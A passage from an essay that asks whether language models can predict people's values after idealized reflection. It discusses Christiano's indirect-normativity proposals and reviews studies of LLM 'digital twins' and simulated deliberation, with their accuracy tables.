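People who gain money or safety can still be competing for status, which is the part of competition that Dai thinks matters most to what people believe and say about morality. Philosophers with tenure still compete for the best journals and students. One who gave up the view that made her famous might be admired for her honesty, but she would also lose her place as its leading defender. Lottery winners can still lose their friends, and rich countries still compete for influence. So if these people's values stayed the same after they became more secure,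 the reason may be that values are stable, or that status was still rewarding the values they already had.

Secure people are also unusual. Lotteries choose winners at random, but only from people who buy tickets. Universities give tenure to people who have won their colleagues' approval, and these people may care about approval more than most. If so, judging by them would lead us to overestimate how much people still seek status once they are secure. People also choose their surroundings to suit what they already believe. In 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Some may have been convinced by arguments they met in their work, but many probably chose the subject because they were already religious.

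Retired professors might be a better group to study, since they no longer need grants or promotion and some go on writing for decades. Researchers could ask them privately about the questions they worked on and compare their answers with what they said before and after tenure. Like a retired councillor, though, they might still be influenced by years of defending their views in public.

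## Computer models that predict people from their past answers

The philosophers who tried to predict their colleagues' opinions in 2009 did badly, but they had only a general impression of what those colleagues thought. A computer model can use hundreds of answers from each person. If it could predict what people would conclude after long reflection, they might not have to do the reflecting.

### A goal defined by someone's conclusions

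*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes a goal of this kind for a powerful AI system. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what is good instead of telling it directly. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) outlines the proposal, someone writes down a mathematical model of one person's brain and specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The brain then chooses a way to score possible outcomes, and the AI system tries to achieve the highest score.

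This defines a goal even if nobody runs the model. The post compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is definite even though nobody could count them. The system would estimate what the brain would choose and act on that estimate. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

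Whoever builds the model has to make ethical choices, even if the goal is defined precisely. For example, hungry people think less clearly and may be less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But people may care about others' suffering partly because they can suffer themselves, and a brain that had never been hungry might care less. The builder also has to decide whose brain to use and how many centuries of reflection to allow. These are much like the choices Carlsmith found arbitrary when he imagined ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years. It is also hard to say which approximations would be good enough, since nobody could run the full model to check.

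Another essay, *implementing our considered judgment*, describes a version that a person could partly check. She takes a few days to answer a question, and meanwhile she can ask an oracle any other question. The oracle tells her what she would have concluded about it after a few days with the same oracle. To find out whether White can win a game of chess, she could ask about each position one move later. Those answers would depend on later positions, and so on until checkmate.

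Let J be the oracle's answers, and R[J] the answers she gives when she can consult J. Her considered judgment is a J for which J = R[J], so further reflection of this kind changes nothing. At least one such J always exists if the oracle may sometimes answer at random, but it needn't be a good one. She could repeat a persuasive mistake whenever the oracle told it to her. According to the essay, a four-year-old with such an oracle would still have poor opinions about economics, and adults may be no better prepared for harder questions.

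In practice, a computer would serve as the oracle by predicting her answers. She would actually spend the few days on each question in a random 1% sample, and the computer would learn from her answers.

Christiano later suggested using predictions to settle disputes. If Alice and Bob can't agree on how to share resources before one of them wins, they could agree that, long afterwards, a machine will divide everything as they would have done if they had never learned who won. Alternatively, if Alice won, she could simulate a Bob who had won, to see how he would have treated her. If she did this carefully enough, neither could be sure that they weren't a simulation the other was running for the same purpose.

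The prediction would have to be very good. In the earlier example, greater power raised Alice's share from 50 units to 70, so a biased prediction could be worth 20 units to her. Alice and the other party would have to choose the machine before either knew whom its errors would favour.

### Predicting a person from an interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. Participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

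The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld each person's answers to the test questions, and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
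| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the test questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on both the interview and the survey predicted people's answers about 92% as well as people predicted their own. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer would already score 59.3%. The simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, which is still an achievement. Demographic facts alone closed almost none of it.

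Simulating people didn't help predict what they did in the games, where they could share money, trust a partner or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when the researchers simply predicted the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Separating Ruth's conviction from her social reward poses the same difficulty, which a two-hour interview didn't solve.

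How the model reached its correct answers also matters. In the interviews, people directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. But a person can't tell an interviewer what she will conclude after a thousand years of reflection, and her life story may give little basis for inferring it.

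### How steady are people's own answers?

People changed about a fifth of their survey answers after two weeks. In the games, their second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Kiley and Vaisey's work suggests that most such changes in survey answers come from people wavering around a settled opinion. If so, a good simulation could predict someone better than her own earlier answers do.

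Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time. Two of their answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 79.5% when p is about 0.88. A simulation that always gave their usual answer would be right about 88% of the time. Many of the real questions had more than two options, so 88% is only a rough figure, but it shows that a simulation could score higher than 79.5%.

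Wavering is a bigger problem for predicting reflection than for predicting a survey. In Freivogel's simulations, different starting commitments often led to different final views. If the councillor would start reflecting from one opinion on Monday and another on Thursday, a forecaster who knew her usual answers might still not know which view she would reach. The forecaster would also need to know whether her answers became steadier with more time and less pressure, and which opinion they settled on.

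### Averages and individuals

Other tests have been less encouraging about predicting individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each given a lot of information about one real person. The information came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personalities, reasoning and preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, and asked their twins the same questions.

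They measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 would score 0.83. For each question, they also measured whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too.

| Information supplied to the model | Average closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
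| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Twins based on hundreds of a person's answers had a somewhat higher correlation than twins based on 14 demographic facts, but their predictions were no closer on average. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculated that a survey of about ten people would have estimated the averages roughly as well.

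These results don't flatly contradict those of Park and colleagues, who used a newer model and included long interviews. Park and colleagues also asked about subjects people had often discussed in those interviews, while Peng's new studies ranged from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Predictions may get worse as the new questions become less like the old ones. If so, the results of ideal reflection would be harder to predict, because it might lead people to questions nobody has asked yet.

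Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain that a good average can be misleading because if we shuffled the twins' answers among the people, the average would stay the same, but we would learn nothing from them about any particular person. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and added one on how partisans see each other, where knowing someone's party should help a lot in predicting their answers. The twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Newer models and more information about people improved some results, but not reliably enough to let researchers question fewer people. Wang and colleagues also mention Centaur (2025), a language model that researchers trained further on human choices in psychology experiments. It improved predictions of choices for people and experiments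 outside its training data, but these were still ordinary laboratory choices.

Some systems try to predict only how groups will answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that uses no interviews or individual records. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. For new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figures for every group would have given an error of 5.6%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing national opinion.

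Whether averages are enough depends on the purpose. Someone planning a long reflection may only need to know roughly how many people would end up favouring something. An idealising subjectivist needs to know what a particular person would want, and can't learn that from a twin that mostly reflects people of the same age and party.

Group predictions can also make people look too similar. Park and colleagues found that even when the model had people's interview and survey answers, the attitudes it simulated correlated more strongly with political ideology than people's real attitudes did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.26). If attitudes are tied to ideology because of alliances, as Pinsof and his colleagues think, a model that relies on this link could become less accurate as conditions for reflection improve.

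### Simulated deliberation

To predict what people would value after reflection, a model has to predict how they change their minds. Few researchers have tested this directly against a real deliberation. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used the records of America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas. The researchers gave five language models 13 demographic facts about each simulated participant and asked the models the poll's questions with and without a balanced briefing.

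The table shows results for five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly. Answers ran from 0 to 10, and a positive change means more hostility. The last column, which includes a forecast of no change, comes from simple arithmetic on the changes.

| | Average change | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
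| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| Forecast of no change | 0 | 0.21 |

Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have worked better than four of the models and about as well as the fifth. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, moving in the opposite direction from the real participants on only 12 of 47 questions.

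The researchers also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The partisans simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became less hostile by 0.75 points, over three times as much as real people did after a weekend of discussion. So when a simulated person changes her answer after reading an argument, we can't assume that the argument caused the change.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. In the main test, they received only the briefing, without the discussions, and information alone had hardly changed people's opinions in earlier polls. The models also had far less information about each person than Park's did, and companies have since released stronger models.

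Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used newer models and let the simulated people talk. They gave six language models descriptions of 640 imaginary Koreans and first compared the simulated opinions with national surveys. With the main model, the simulated share of each group favouring a position was off by 29 percentage points on average. When two groups of real people differed, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

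The simulated people then discussed the questions in groups of six for three rounds. They answered each other's points, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. But with five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same even when each simulated person could see only its own earlier remarks. A brief reminder of their original positions made the simulated people change sides much less often.

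Groups that started all on one side, all on the other, or evenly split also finished close together on six of the seven questions tested this way. The groups seem to have moved towards opinions the language model already favoured, since the national surveys' results fell outside the range of these end points on five of the questions. Their agreement may therefore not show that reflection leads to one answer, even though similar agreement among real people might suggest that. Someone who used such a simulation to predict what Alice and Bob would have agreed on might mostly learn what the model tends to say.

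Jang and colleagues also simulated 498 participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulations used each person's answers to the first survey but didn't reproduce the group's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

Despite these failures, Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments, since the simulated people produced a wide range of them on both sides. A councillor who hears mostly from her allies could ask a model for the best objections to the building limit and judge them herself. This would help her reflect without anyone having to trust a prediction of what she would conclude.

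### Testing under better conditions

Better models may overcome many of these failures, but we can only score a model on answers that people have given. A simulation could predict all of Ruth's and Martin's current votes and still not show that only Ruth would keep supporting most limits without the social reward.

*implementing our considered judgment* describes a similar problem. A computer could correctly predict a person's answers to 99.999% of random questions and be wrong about every question that matters, because nearly all random questions are meaningless. The essay's solution is to train the computer on the kinds of questions people will later ask it. This works for questions a person can settle in a few days, since she can sometimes answer them herself, but the computer can't be trained this way on answers that would take ten thousand years of safe, fully informed thought, because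 nobody can supply even one.

The best reply is to improve conditions step by step and see whether the predictions stay accurate. Researchers could ask a model to predict what particular people will think after a weekend of balanced discussion. They could then repeat the test with people given a month of paid leave to think, and later with people given a guaranteed income for several years and a promise that their opinions will be kept private. They would have to record the predictions in advance and use events from after the model's training, so the results couldn't be in its training data. The predictions should also be more accurate than a forecast that nobody's views will change.

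Suppose the correlation between predicted and actual changes of mind was 0.60 after the weekend, 0.58 after the month and 0.56 after the years of security. We would have some reason to trust the model a little beyond the conditions we had tested. If the figures were 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, we would have good reason not to trust it beyond those conditions.

The models in these studies currently fail at about the first step. A model that passed several steps could still fail at a later one, when people lost something that all the earlier steps had left in place. For instance, people with a guaranteed income would still want their friends' respect, and the decay in reasoning that Dai fears might take longer than a few years.

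People may also answer differently when the predictions have consequences. Participants in these studies had little reason to mislead the researchers. But if a machine were going to divide the world's resources according to what it predicted people would want after reflection, Martin would have a strong reason to exaggerate his convictions in the interview to secure a larger share for what he values.
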